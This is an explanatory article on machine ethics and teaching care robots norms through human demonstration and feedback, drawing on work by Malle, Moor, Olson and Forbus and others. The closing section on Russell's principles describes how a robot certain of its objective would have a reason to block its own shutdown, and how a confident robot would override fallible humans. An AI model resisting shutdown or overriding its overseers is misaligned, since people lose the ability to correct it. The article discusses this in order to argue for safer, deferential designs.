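# Teaching robots ethics through human demonstration and feedback

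## What it means for a robot to learn ethics

Researchers in machine ethics, which combines computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines that can act ethically without a person directing every step. Some propose that robots learn ethics from people, who would show a robot what to do, tell it what they expect and correct its mistakes. Others would write the rules beforehand, and some would keep robots out of moral decisions altogether. Most of the situations at issue are ordinary, such as deciding when to insist, when to leave somebody alone and whom to tell.

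A care robot in a nursing home brings a resident her medicine, and she refuses it. The robot could ask again, explain what the medicine is for, put it away or call a nurse. A robot with a strong enough arm could also try to force her to take it. *Blurred lines*, a study of home-based care, found that the most common ethical challenge for staff was patients refusing or resisting care, because respect for a patient's wishes conflicted with the duty to keep her from harm. According to AZoRobotics, the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to remind patients about their medicine. If a missed dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller, the robot backs off.

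### From sensing to action

Most robots repeat a loop called sense–plan–act. Cameras and microphones capture the robot's surroundings, perception software turns the raw signals into a description of the situation, a planner picks an action to suit that description, and motors and loudspeakers carry it out. Things can go wrong before any question of ethics comes up. For example, if the software mistakes "not now" for "no", the planner will pick an action for the wrong situation.

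Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *A Value Driven Agent*, described a loop of this kind for the Nao. The robot represents its situation with items such as "medication reminder time", "reminded", "refused medication", "persistent immobility" and "low battery". It uses an ethical principle to compare the available actions based on these items, then sends the preferable one to its actuators, the parts that move. However good its principle, a robot working from these items alone could not treat a confused refusal differently from a clear-headed one.

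The ethical controller is the part of a robot's control system that chooses, ranks or blocks actions on ethical grounds. In the Andersons' design, it chooses them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed something more like a filter for military robots, an "ethical governor". *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) explains that every proposed action must pass through this governor, which allows only those that satisfy a stored set of constraints. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes a third arrangement, in which a simulator runs beside the main loop, predicts the outcome of each possible action and adjusts the robot's choice. Winfield's team used it in a robot that intercepts others heading for danger. A pure filter could stop the robot from forcing the tablet on the resident, but it could not add calling a nurse to the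 robot's options. A robot that has learned its whole behaviour from examples may have no separate ethical controller.

### Policies and rewards

The usual mathematical model of a robot's choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *s* (the tablet is due, the resident has refused, the resident has taken it), a set of actions *a*, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives a numerical score for taking that action in that state. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that gives the robot its next action in each situation. A learning system searches for the policy with the highest expected total of

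R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that matters has to be part of the state. If the resident has refused twice already today and the state records only the latest refusal, the robot will treat the third as though it were the first.

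Some made-up numbers show where the ethics goes. Suppose a designer awards 10 points for a swallowed tablet and takes off 2 for asking again after a refusal, and suppose three residents in ten change their minds at the second request. Asking again is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 point on average. Walking away is worth nothing, so the best policy is to ask again. Raise the cost of asking to 4 points and its worth drops to −1, and now the best policy is to walk away. Next, fit the robot with an arm that can get the tablet down nine times in ten. If nobody thought to put a price on force, forcing the tablet is worth 9 points and beats everything else. The arithmetic is trivial. But the moral question has moved into the numbers, and either somebody has to supply them or the robot has to learn them. (A robot can also copy a policy straight from examples, with no reward function in between.)

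### What people can show a robot, and what they can tell it

In a demonstration, a person performs the task or steers the robot through it so that the robot can learn from the example. A nurse might do the evening round while the robot records each situation and what she does in it. Feedback is a person's response to what the robot did or proposes: a score, a choice between options, a correction or a reason.

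A good nurse never forces a tablet on a resident who is able to decide for herself, so the nurse's demonstrations contain no example of forcing and don't show how bad it would be. Feedback can show this, but only after the robot has used force or proposed to, and it is clearly better to correct the robot when it proposes force. Feedback that gives a reason, such as "It's only a painkiller", is more useful than a score because it identifies which feature of the situation the robot should look for next time.

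What a robot learns also depends heavily on what the people giving feedback think they are rating. Participants in *Ethics 4.0* judged human and robot healthcare agents whose patient refused medication. They found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal and saw the agent that did so as warmer, but they saw the agent that put the patient's health above her wishes as more competent and more trustworthy. A robot trained on acceptability ratings could well learn the opposite policy from one trained on trustworthiness ratings, even if the same people gave both.

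Such scores may also express different things. A preference is one person's ranking of the options, such as a resident preferring to have her tablets after tea. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) adopts a definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed residents, staff, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy. They gave each person cards bearing 14 values, including autonomy, safety and privacy, and asked them to pick the three that mattered most for each of the robot's tasks.

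People who share the same values can still disagree about what to do, because they can rank those values differently. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. The groups reached similar decisions about an older adult who ignored a robot's medicine reminders, but they disagreed about a camera that watched for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted filming to stop on request, while caregivers considered observation part of their duty.

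A norm is more definite than a value. It is an instruction to act or not act in a given context, which members of a community mostly follow and demand of each other. "Do not force medicine on a resident who understands what she is refusing" is a norm. A nurse might prefer to break it on a busy evening, but her colleagues would object if she did, whereas nobody would object in that way to a resident changing her mind about tea.

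Preferences are therefore a poor substitute for the other two. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares medication systems that ask for confirmation, systems that act but let users undo the action, and fully automatic ones. It treats whether users like automation as only part of the ethical question. A resident may happily choose the fully automatic version and lose some privacy or independence she also values.

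### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, set out a classification that researchers still use. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A plain delivery cart is one, even if it has no ethics programmed into it. One caregiver in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) could imagine patients being afraid of a robotic medicine cart as it moved, and that fear would be an ethical consequence.

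An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount. A medicine dispenser that cannot release a double dose would be another. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable course of action when principles conflict. A robot would do this if it weighed the resident's refusal against the danger of a missed dose. A full ethical agent, such as the nurse, makes such judgements too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will.

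The distinction between implicit and explicit agents is hard to apply. Sharkey suggests that Arkin's governor and Winfield's robots might fit better among the implicit agents, close to the cash machine, since each works in a narrow setting and Winfield's cannot justify their decisions. A robot trained by demonstration is even harder to classify, because it might leave residents in peace when they refuse without having any representation of autonomy. Moor wanted explicit agents to act *from* ethics and not merely according to it, and allowed that training a neural network might be one way to achieve this. But an observer cannot tell from good behaviour on the evening round whether the network has learned a principle or only a habit.

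### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

A separate classification, from *Artificial Morality* by Allen, Smit and Wallach, concerns how ethics gets into the machine. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, calls it the most influential scheme of its type.

In a top-down approach, designers start from a stated theory or set of rules. They might give the care robot the rule that a competent adult's refusal is final. This makes the robot's behavior predictable, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) adds that such systems are generally easier to verify, because engineers can draw on a long history of checking programs built on symbolic reasoning. But someone has to translate "competent" into something the robot can detect in a tired woman at eight in the evening, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that such translation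 can lose or distort what the human experts knew.

In a bottom-up approach, the robot acquires its ethics from experience, examples and feedback. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, describes a system that tries out courses of action and learns from rewards for the praiseworthy ones. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) notes that a robot can also learn from labelled cases. No one has to define competence in advance, but the robot may learn the wrong rule or fail on a case unlike any in its training. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, noted that engineers might copy the software of one morally educated system into others, a practical advantage that human parents lack.

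Hybrid approaches combine stated principles with learning. In their earlier work on refused treatment, for example, the Andersons took principles from medical ethics, including respect for autonomy and the avoidance of harm. As Sharkey recounts, they then had a program learn how those principles interact from cases with agreed answers. The program learned that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal when the decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great deal of good.

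In a 2025 talk, Winfield reverses two of these terms, calling training "top-down" and rules "bottom-up".

Teaching by demonstration and feedback is a bottom-up approach, or the learned part of a hybrid one. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) thought that a developmental approach, modelled on how children acquire a sense of morality, might be the most practicable, but they cautioned that this process is not very reliable at producing moral human beings.

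### What "human levels of ethics" can mean

People who hope that robots will reach human levels of ethics may mean any of three things. Human-level conduct means following the relevant norms about as reliably as ordinary people do in the same situations. Human-level judgement means reaching and explaining moral verdicts about as well as people do, including in new cases. Moral agency means acting for moral reasons and being answerable for what one does.

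A care robot could have one fixed routine for when a resident refuses a tablet. It puts the tablet away, makes a note and calls a nurse if the drug is on a list. Over a year it might treat residents as well as the night staff do, which would be human-level conduct on this task. But it could not explain why it put the tablet away. The routine also does not cover deceit, so the robot would have no guidance if the resident's daughter suggested hiding the tablet in yoghurt.

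A program might discuss the yoghurt sensibly, noting that the daughter means well, explaining why secrecy matters and asking whether the resident understands her illness. Moor thought that asking for justifications was the most credible way to test a robot's ethical competence, because humans so often disagree about the verdicts themselves. This program would do well on such a test. Yet if it controlled a robot that misheard refusals, or pressed the cup too hard against a resident's lips, its conduct would be poor. Tolmeijer and colleagues likewise distinguish systems that judge an action from systems that select one or carry it out.

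Neither machine needs to be a moral agent. Sharkey notes that the Andersons distinguish performing the morally correct action from moral responsibility, which implies intentionality and free will. Responsibility is also a practical worry on the ward. A caregiver in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* raised the issue of accountability if a robot malfunctions while moving a patient. Moral agency does not guarantee good conduct. A nurse who loses her temper and forces the tablet down is a moral agent, which is why people blame her, and a robot with the same capacities could fail in the same way. Such a robot would still need some judgement, because the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition, which Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, requires a moral agent to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases.

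Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, hold that machines as good as humans at moral reasoning would have to be full ethical agents, with consciousness and free will. Moor, by contrast, argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and that in ethics too the crucial thing seems to be that the robot receives the necessary information and processes it acceptably. Moor's argument seems stronger, because a robot's explanation of why the tablet went back in the drawer can be sound or unsound whether or not the robot is conscious.

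Human conduct is also an uncertain standard for robots. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 2,150 participants read about a doctor ordering a human or robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. Participants preferred nurses who respected the patient's autonomy, and they were more accepting of forced medication by a human than by a robot. A robot that faithfully copied human nurses, including their lapses, might therefore still fall short of what people ask of robots.

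### Five views of where a robot's ethics should come from

Some researchers hold that a robot should learn norms gradually from what people show it, tell it and correct, much as children do, and a few of them say it could not reach a human standard any other way. Others would have the robot infer the values behind people's demonstrations and feedback, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Another proposal is to start from existing human text and video, which record a vast amount of good and bad conduct. Advocates of written rules want designers to specify all of a robot's ethics in advance, or to set a framework within which it learns the rest. Some critics would keep moral decisions away from robots, so that when a resident refuses her medication, a person decides what happens next.

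## The case for teaching robots norms as people teach children

### Turing's child machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked how anyone could write a program that converses as well as an adult. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested writing one that "simulates the child's" mind and then educating it. Turing hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and guessed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child. Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching. But a pupil taught only this way could receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it got, so Turing also wanted a way to give the machine instructions in symbols.

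Turing's proposal was about intelligence, and later researchers extended it to ethics. The roboticist Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, quotes Turing's passage and concludes that robots should learn ethical rules by dealing with people, and that engineers should not code any. The most developed argument for teaching robots does not rule out all coded rules.

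### Too many norms to program

That argument comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A robot that works among people has to follow the norms of their community.
2. Human norms are too numerous, and depend too much on context, for anyone to program them all in advance.
3. People acquire these norms by observing others and learning from teachers.
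4. So robots will have to acquire norms in the same ways.

Malle defended the first step in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). Human behaviour varies too much for a robot to rely on preprogrammed responses, so a robot that looks after people has to decide some things for itself. People can predict one another partly because they know the same norms, and a robot that knew those norms could predict people more easily.

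Malle speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language. They also know when one norm overrides another, and that a punch is acceptable in a boxing ring but not outside it. This complexity also makes learning hard. According to DARPA (2017), the US military research agency that funded some of Malle's work, human norms are "extremely difficult" for machines to learn because observation, inference and instruction are uncertain inputs.

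The second step is also much less convincing for a robot with one job. Malle points out in the Robohub article that robots of the near future will have specific roles, which greatly reduces the number of norms each must know. An elder-care robot does not need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. If a robot needs few enough norms, someone might be able to write them all down.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth does not quite follow. If nobody can program every norm, a robot has to get some of them another way, but the fact that people learn by watching and listening does not show that a robot must. Malle and Scheutz came closest to saying that it must in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), where they wrote that raising robots among people "may be the only way" to expose them to the range of moral situations that people meet. The remark is hedged, and it concerns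 how a robot could come across enough moral situations to learn from.

Anyone who claims that only an upbringing like a child's could bring a robot to human levels of ethics must also assume that recordings of human life cannot substitute for living among people, and that designers cannot fill the gaps with written norms. They must also assume that such an upbringing would work on a robot, which may lack whatever makes it work in children.

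Malle does not accept the first two of these premises. The Robohub article suggests showing robots film and television, because they cannot spend years in a family home as children do. On written norms, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) calls a hybrid approach "the safest and most effective way" to build such agents for the foreseeable future. Scientists would identify the legal, moral and social norms for the robot's role and build them in, and the robot would update them by learning. So the leading advocates of teaching consider it necessary but not enough by itself.

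### What a robot would have to learn, and how children learn it

Malle divides moral competence into five elements. A robot would need a system of norms and a moral vocabulary, meaning the words and concepts people use to talk about things such as blame, excuses and permission. It would use both in moral judgement, moral action and moral communication. Suppose a care robot walks into a resident's room without knocking and finds her half dressed. It needs a norm about knocking to recognise that anything is wrong. It would then use judgement to tell its own blunder from a colleague's deliberate rudeness, act by leaving and knocking, and communicate by apologising and promising to do better. Malle treats the norms as a prerequisite for judgement, action and communication.

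Malle takes two learning mechanisms from child development. Infants notice regularities in what people do, especially in daily routines. Once they know what is normal, they can notice departures from it and how other people respond. A severe response indicates a strict rule, while a mild response or none indicates a habit of convenience. A robot could do something similar by recording how staff enter bedrooms and what happens when somebody barges in. Malle thinks finding the regularities is computationally manageable but that measuring the strength of people's responses is harder, because the robot has to follow events over time and not just classify a picture.

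Observation cannot teach a child everything. If everyone obeys a prohibition there is nothing to see, and a child who has never been to a funeral has had no chance to observe one. The other mechanism is teaching, which ranges from showing to telling to demanding. A robot that learns from teaching must keep track of where each instruction applies, because "be quiet" in a bedroom at night is no guide to the dining room at noon. Children do as adults tell them partly because they are so attached to approval and so sensitive to exclusion, and a robot has neither trait unless somebody builds it in. (Whether children's moral learning really works like this is a separate question in psychology.)

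### A norm in five parts

Malle and colleagues at Brown University turned these ideas into a design procedure in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020). Designers first find out which norms people in a particular place hold and store them in a "starting norm base", so the system, unlike an infant, begins with some norms already in place. A program without a body uses these norms to plan tasks. People from the community correct its plans, and the corrections produce a "refined norm base". The designers repeat the cycle with richer material, moving from text to photographs, video and virtual reality. They put a physical robot to work only when it obeys the norms reliably and its users trust it.

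The procedure needs a format for norms, and the group writes each one as

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the deontic force, which measures how strongly people require or forbid the action, on a scale from −1 (forbidden) through 0 (optional) to +1 (required). P is the prevalence, or how far the community actually obeys. For the norm of knocking, S might be the staff and residents of one nursing home, C bringing medicine to a bedroom, and A knocking. If people there insist on it fairly strongly but remember only six times in ten, D_f might be +0.8 and P 0.6. A robot that is unsure of a value can store an interval in place of a single number.

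Teachers can express a norm's strength in words rather than decimals. The group found that people agree substantially on how to order English phrases by strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions and from "suggested" to "required" for prescriptions (norms that tell people to do something). A nurse could therefore tell the robot that knocking is required, and the software would convert the phrase to a number.

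The starting norm base can be pictured as a cube, with contexts along one edge, actions along another and deontic force along the third. Each filled cell is a norm of the form

N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

which attaches a force to one action in one context. A slice through the cube gives the robot its norm set for one context. Most of the actions it can perform have no entry in a given slice, and it treats those as irrelevant there. This keeps planning manageable, but a forgotten prohibition then looks exactly like an irrelevant action. If nobody thought to enter a norm against hiding tablets in yoghurt, the robot has no reason to hesitate.

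The robot also has to know which norms apply where it is. Malle and colleagues would begin with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a patient's room, train an image-recognition network to identify them, and add finer distinctions later. For example, a robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer if the patient asks a question. The group handles such apparent contradictions by treating a room where the patient has asked a question as a variant of the original context, with its own norms.

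### Are norms really tied to contexts?

The sparse cube relies on people having a small and distinctive set of norms for each place, and the Brown group ran two experiments to test this. In the first, 80 people recruited online each saw four pictures from a set of eight, which included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. Some participants typed what one is "supposed to do here" and others typed what one is "not allowed to do here", with up to a minute per picture. They listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

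The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each type for each scene, which gave them 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Of the prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the prohibitions. These results support the claim that norms depend on context much more strongly for prescriptions than for prohibitions. More than half of the common prohibitions appeared in more than one scene, so a designer could write those once and reuse them across scenes.

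In the second experiment, 100 people looked at a scene and pressed a key to say whether each of 14 actions was prescribed or prohibited there. Half the actions came from the first experiment's answers for that scene and half from its answers for other scenes. More than nine people in ten quickly recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the scene. They were slower and less accurate at recognising which prohibitions belonged. The group concluded that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because they guide its actions and because people will think of them at once.

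However, participants also accepted about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes. Malle and colleagues regard context-specificity as very strong in both experiments, but this result suggests that the 87.5% figure partly reflects which norms come to mind first. Hardly anyone would think to list "wear clothes" for a boardroom, though the norm applies there. The experiments also don't show that norms are too numerous to program. Participants had only one minute per picture, which was too short to list every norm, and half a dozen norms per room seems few enough for a person to type in. For a real nurse robot, the group would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people concerned.

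### Planning at the lowest cost

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action's value depends on the state it leads to, but norms often concern the action itself. A patient ends up informed whether she is given bad news politely or bluntly, yet people care how she is told. A designer could add the patient's feelings to the state, but then the robot would have to detect them. A robot that follows a norm of politeness can deliver the news politely without predicting the effects, because it relies on the community's judgement that following the norm will turn out acceptably.

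Malle and colleagues therefore use deontic force as the common measure for everything the robot considers. Even efficiency becomes a norm, a mild prescription with a force of perhaps +0.3. The robot looks for a plan that achieves its task with the least total norm violation. It gets no reward for obeying norms, because it would otherwise accumulate endless credit for all the prohibitions it is not breaking at any moment, such as those against the countless ways of crashing into furniture.

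People correct the robot in the Norm Learning Game. A teacher sets the context with a sentence such as "You are at the front desk" and gives the robot a task. The robot proposes a plan, and people from the community where it will work say what is wrong with the plan. Because the robot acts only in text or virtual reality, it can propose something terrible without hurting anyone. This matters most for prohibitions, which people are less inclined to teach than prescriptions. The robot can also compare feedback from all its teachers, point out contradictions and ask the teachers what they meant.

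A teacher can correct three kinds of error. If the robot has mistaken its context, the teacher names the right one ("No, we aren't in the patient room") and may point out the features that identify it. If the robot's norm set is incomplete, the teacher adds a norm, such as that the robot must ask the chief physician's permission before collecting pain medication. If the robot gives a norm the wrong weight, the teacher tells it that something else is more important. In the simplest version of the game, teachers choose from fixed types of feedback, and the robot can take only a limited set of actions.

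Suppose a nurse robot is bringing a resident her evening tablet, and its norm set for this context contains four prescriptions, shown here with invented forces. It should see that she gets her medicine on time (+0.9), announce itself (+0.4), be quiet (+0.3) and be efficient (+0.3). The simplest way to compare plans is to add up the forces of the norms each would break.

| Plan | Norms it breaks | Cost before correction | Cost after correction |
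|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight in and hand her the tablet | Announce yourself | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Knock, say who is there, wait for an answer, go in | Be quiet; be efficient | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Come back in an hour | Medicine on time; be efficient | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At first the robot proposes to walk straight in, because it ranks that plan highest. A nurse playing the game tells it that announcing itself is more important. The robot raises the force of that norm from +0.4 to +0.8, and knocking becomes the highest-ranked plan.

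The robot can't tell from the nurse's remark how far to raise the number, since anything above +0.6 would produce the same new plan. Cutting "be quiet" to +0.05 would also produce that plan. The robot would then knock this evening as the nurse wished, but it might also make noise in the room while the resident slept. It needs more corrections, or a word like "required", to choose the right change.

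Adding up penalties has a more serious weakness. If the resident refuses the tablet, and the norm against forcing it on her has the strongest value on the scale, −1, then using force breaks that one norm for a penalty of 1.0. Respecting her refusal and coming back later breaks the norms about punctual medicine and efficiency, for a penalty of 1.2. The plan with the lowest total penalty is to force her. Because the scale stops at 1, enough ordinary norms can always outweigh an absolute prohibition if the planner adds them. Malle and colleagues do allow for a threshold at which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades one norm against another. Designers could also make the penalty rise steeply near the ends of the scale, or exempt a few prohibitions from trade-offs. But somebody has to write all of these rules in advance.

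### Has anyone tested it?

According to the 2020 paper, a full test of the model was "yet to come". The Brown group has since tested parts of it, mostly in simulation.

*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that learned to cross a grid of 50 squares to reach a goal while avoiding squares of prohibited colours. Its teachers, which were also programs, could either give the correct move (instruction) or score the move the robot had just made (evaluation). More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal. Mixtures of the two worked well, and 70% instruction with 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise.

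The study also found that teaching can go wrong when the robot misunderstands what the teacher is scoring. One simulated teacher scored the robot's whole current policy by its long-term consequences, but the robot treated each score as feedback on its latest step. With this teacher, far-sighted robots reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted robots broke few norms but rarely reached it. A human teacher who shakes her head at a robot's general approach could easily cause the same confusion.

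The grid task differs greatly from the norm cube. The robot learned a numerical score for each of five colours, so its norms were a reward function, whereas the 2020 paper had argued for treating rewards as one more kind of norm. The task also did not include different contexts with their own norms. Hsiung and colleagues left human teachers, large sets of context-specific norms and disagreement between teachers to future work. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) also used navigation in a grid world, but let teachers say which rooms were acceptable without steering the robot through each one, which made learning faster.

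*Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* belongs to a separate line of experiments with human teachers. Participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, where they could either instruct it or evaluate what it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. They switched between the two according to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that people also respond to their growing trust in the robot. These results support building a robot that learns from both telling and correcting, as Turing wanted. They also mean that two robots with the same gaps in their norms could be taught quite differently if one merely looked more competent.

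No published study seems to have carried out the full process of collecting norms on a real ward, refining them in the game with the ward's staff and then putting a robot to work there. Scheutz and Little keep explicit norms in the learning process by another method. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, they use expert demonstrations to work out which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. The learner has to take the obligatory actions, so it has far fewer possibilities to explore.

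### Teaching norms in plain language

Most nurses and relatives would rather teach a robot by talking to it than by choosing from fixed types of feedback. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) built a system that learns norms from English sentences. It parses each sentence and fills in a "norm frame" with slots for the behaviour, the context, the evaluation (whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible) and the prevalence (from "never" to "continuously"). "You should not eat in the bathroom" fills the evaluation slot, while "People often sing at recitals" fills the prevalence slot.

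The separate slots let the system distinguish what people do from what they ought to do. Under Malle's definition, something is a norm only if enough people both demand it and follow it. Olson and Forbus consider that too optimistic, because cheating is common even though almost everyone condemns it. On a ward where staff are supposed to knock but seldom do, their system could store both facts, so a robot using it would not have to conclude from the staff's behaviour that knocking is optional.

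Teachers contradict one another, and the system combines their statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a form of probability that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. In the paper's example, a bus driver tells the system it may eat on the bus. The system assigns 0.9 of its belief to "optional" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because it treats no teacher as fully reliable. Then a friend says it should not eat on the bus, which assigns 0.9 to "impermissible" and again leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The combination rule multiplies the two sets of numbers. The product 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 represents a contradiction, so the rule discards it. That leaves 0.09 for "optional", 0.09 for "impermissible" and 0.01 uncommitted. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05.

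Three more opinions follow: another friend forbids eating, a stranger recommends it and a sign allows it. The system finishes with about 0.48 on "optional", 0.48 on "impermissible" and 0.04 on "obligatory". Almost nothing is left uncommitted, so the result indicates near certainty that the evidence is evenly split. A person would probably have followed the driver and the sign, which represent the bus company, over a friend's advice. The system gives every source the same value, 0.9, but it records the source of each opinion, so a later version could give more weight to people with authority.

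To test the system, Olson and Forbus gave it 100 sentences that taught norms, many adapted from etiquette books and websites, and 135 that did not. It extracted a norm from each of the 100 and wrongly extracted one from only four of the other 135. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The questions covered the same norms as the lessons, so the perfect score shows that the system understood and retained simple sentences, but not that it could apply "Do not yell in the library" to a chapel. The researchers also set aside the question of whether the norms were good, and a system like this would learn a cruel norm from its teachers as readily as a kind one.

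### Growing up in a body

A robot that learns norms as sentences still has no reason to want anyone's approval, and Malle thinks wanting approval is part of why children listen. Researchers in developmental robotics, who build robots that acquire skills in stages as infants do, have tried to give robots a similar motive.

Rolf, Crook and Steil (2019), in *From social interaction to ethical AI*, think the debate about robot ethics has spent too long on dilemmas that people cannot agree about. They propose the more modest target of a robot that learns what the people around it find socially acceptable. It would learn this from social rewards, and something like needs would connect those rewards to its goals and to what it communicates. The paper is a roadmap of questions and possible experiments and does not present a finished robot. Social acceptability is clearly easier to measure than goodness,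 but a robot in a badly run nursing home might learn that it is acceptable to ignore the call bell.

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose that a robot's values should begin in its own body. The robot would have simulated hormones and a "physiology" of internal variables that it must keep within bounds, so some things would be good or bad for it before anyone taught it anything. It would then develop by interacting with people and watching them interact. In their central example, a robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. It connects the cry with the blow, holds the attacker responsible and reacts with something like anger or compassion, which moves it to protest or step in.

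The emotions in this scheme are quantities that a program can compute. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing does not arrive, and relief when the bad thing does not. The overall value of an emotional state is

V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Shame works like fear of scorn or some other social punishment, and pride works like hope for praise. Suppose a robot could finish its round sooner by taking the tablet cup out of a resident's hand, but it has seen a nurse scold somebody for doing this. If its hope for an early finish is 0.2 and its shame is 0.7, taking the cup is worth −0.5, so the robot leaves it alone. It has learned this from seeing someone else scolded, without offending anyone itself.

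This is the most direct attempt to satisfy the premise that an upbringing could work on a robot. Balkenius and colleagues even expect such robots to feel guilt, shame and pride. A number in a program may not amount to a feeling, but the learning mechanism does not require it to. The robot does need to read faces and voices correctly, work out who caused what and infer what people are trying to do. These are three of the seven competences the paper lists, and it outlines how to achieve them.

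Pitti argues that a robot should learn ethics through its senses and movements, by imitation and by trial and error, together with everything else it learns. This would rule out most of the ethical controllers built so far, which are separate modules that engineers plug in. Malle's 2019 paper objects to this kind of learning because a robot that has only learned how to behave, with no explicit representation of norms, cannot say which norm it is following or notice that two of them conflict. Pitti's partial answer is to use Bayesian methods. The robot would hold hypotheses about its situation and revise them as evidence came in, and engineers could trace its decisions back to those hypotheses and explain them to a user.

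The disagreement about trial and error is harder to resolve. Pitti accepts that a robot must be free to act, and perhaps to fail, while it tests its hypotheses. Malle and colleagues (2019) do not want robots experimenting on people to learn what is appropriate, and they note that building a virtual world for practice may be as hard as building in the norms. The Brown group still chose to have the robot make its mistakes in a game, where nobody gets hurt but the robot has none of the bodily experience that Pitti thinks ethics has to develop from.

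## The case for inferring values from demonstrations and feedback

Malle's norm base holds norms that somebody has put into words. People also care about many things they never think to mention, and some researchers want robots to infer these from what people do. A resident who always takes a longer route to avoid the television room reveals something about what she wants, even if she can't explain it.

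### Russell's three principles

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this approach its best-known form. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out Russell's three principles, which are roughly these:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. The robot starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
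3. What the robot learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, for anything a person cares about, including moral concerns. His proposal is unusual because the robot is uncertain what those preferences are. A robot that was sure of its objective would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not finish the job afterwards, but an uncertain robot has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a model in which a robot can act at once, defer to a person or do nothing.

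This example of the model uses invented numbers. A robot is about to open a resident's curtains at seven in the morning and estimates a 70% chance that she wants this. Opening them is worth 10 points if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Opening them without asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the robot asks first and she always answers correctly, it opens the curtains only when she wants them open, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average.

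Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking is then worth 10 × (0.7 − *e*), which drops below 4 once *e* exceeds 0.3. With stakes like these, the robot does better by asking only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that was 99% sure would override anyone who erred more than one time in a hundred. This explains why Russell wants the uncertainty to last. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says the machine may keep learning about preferences but "will never achieve complete certainty".

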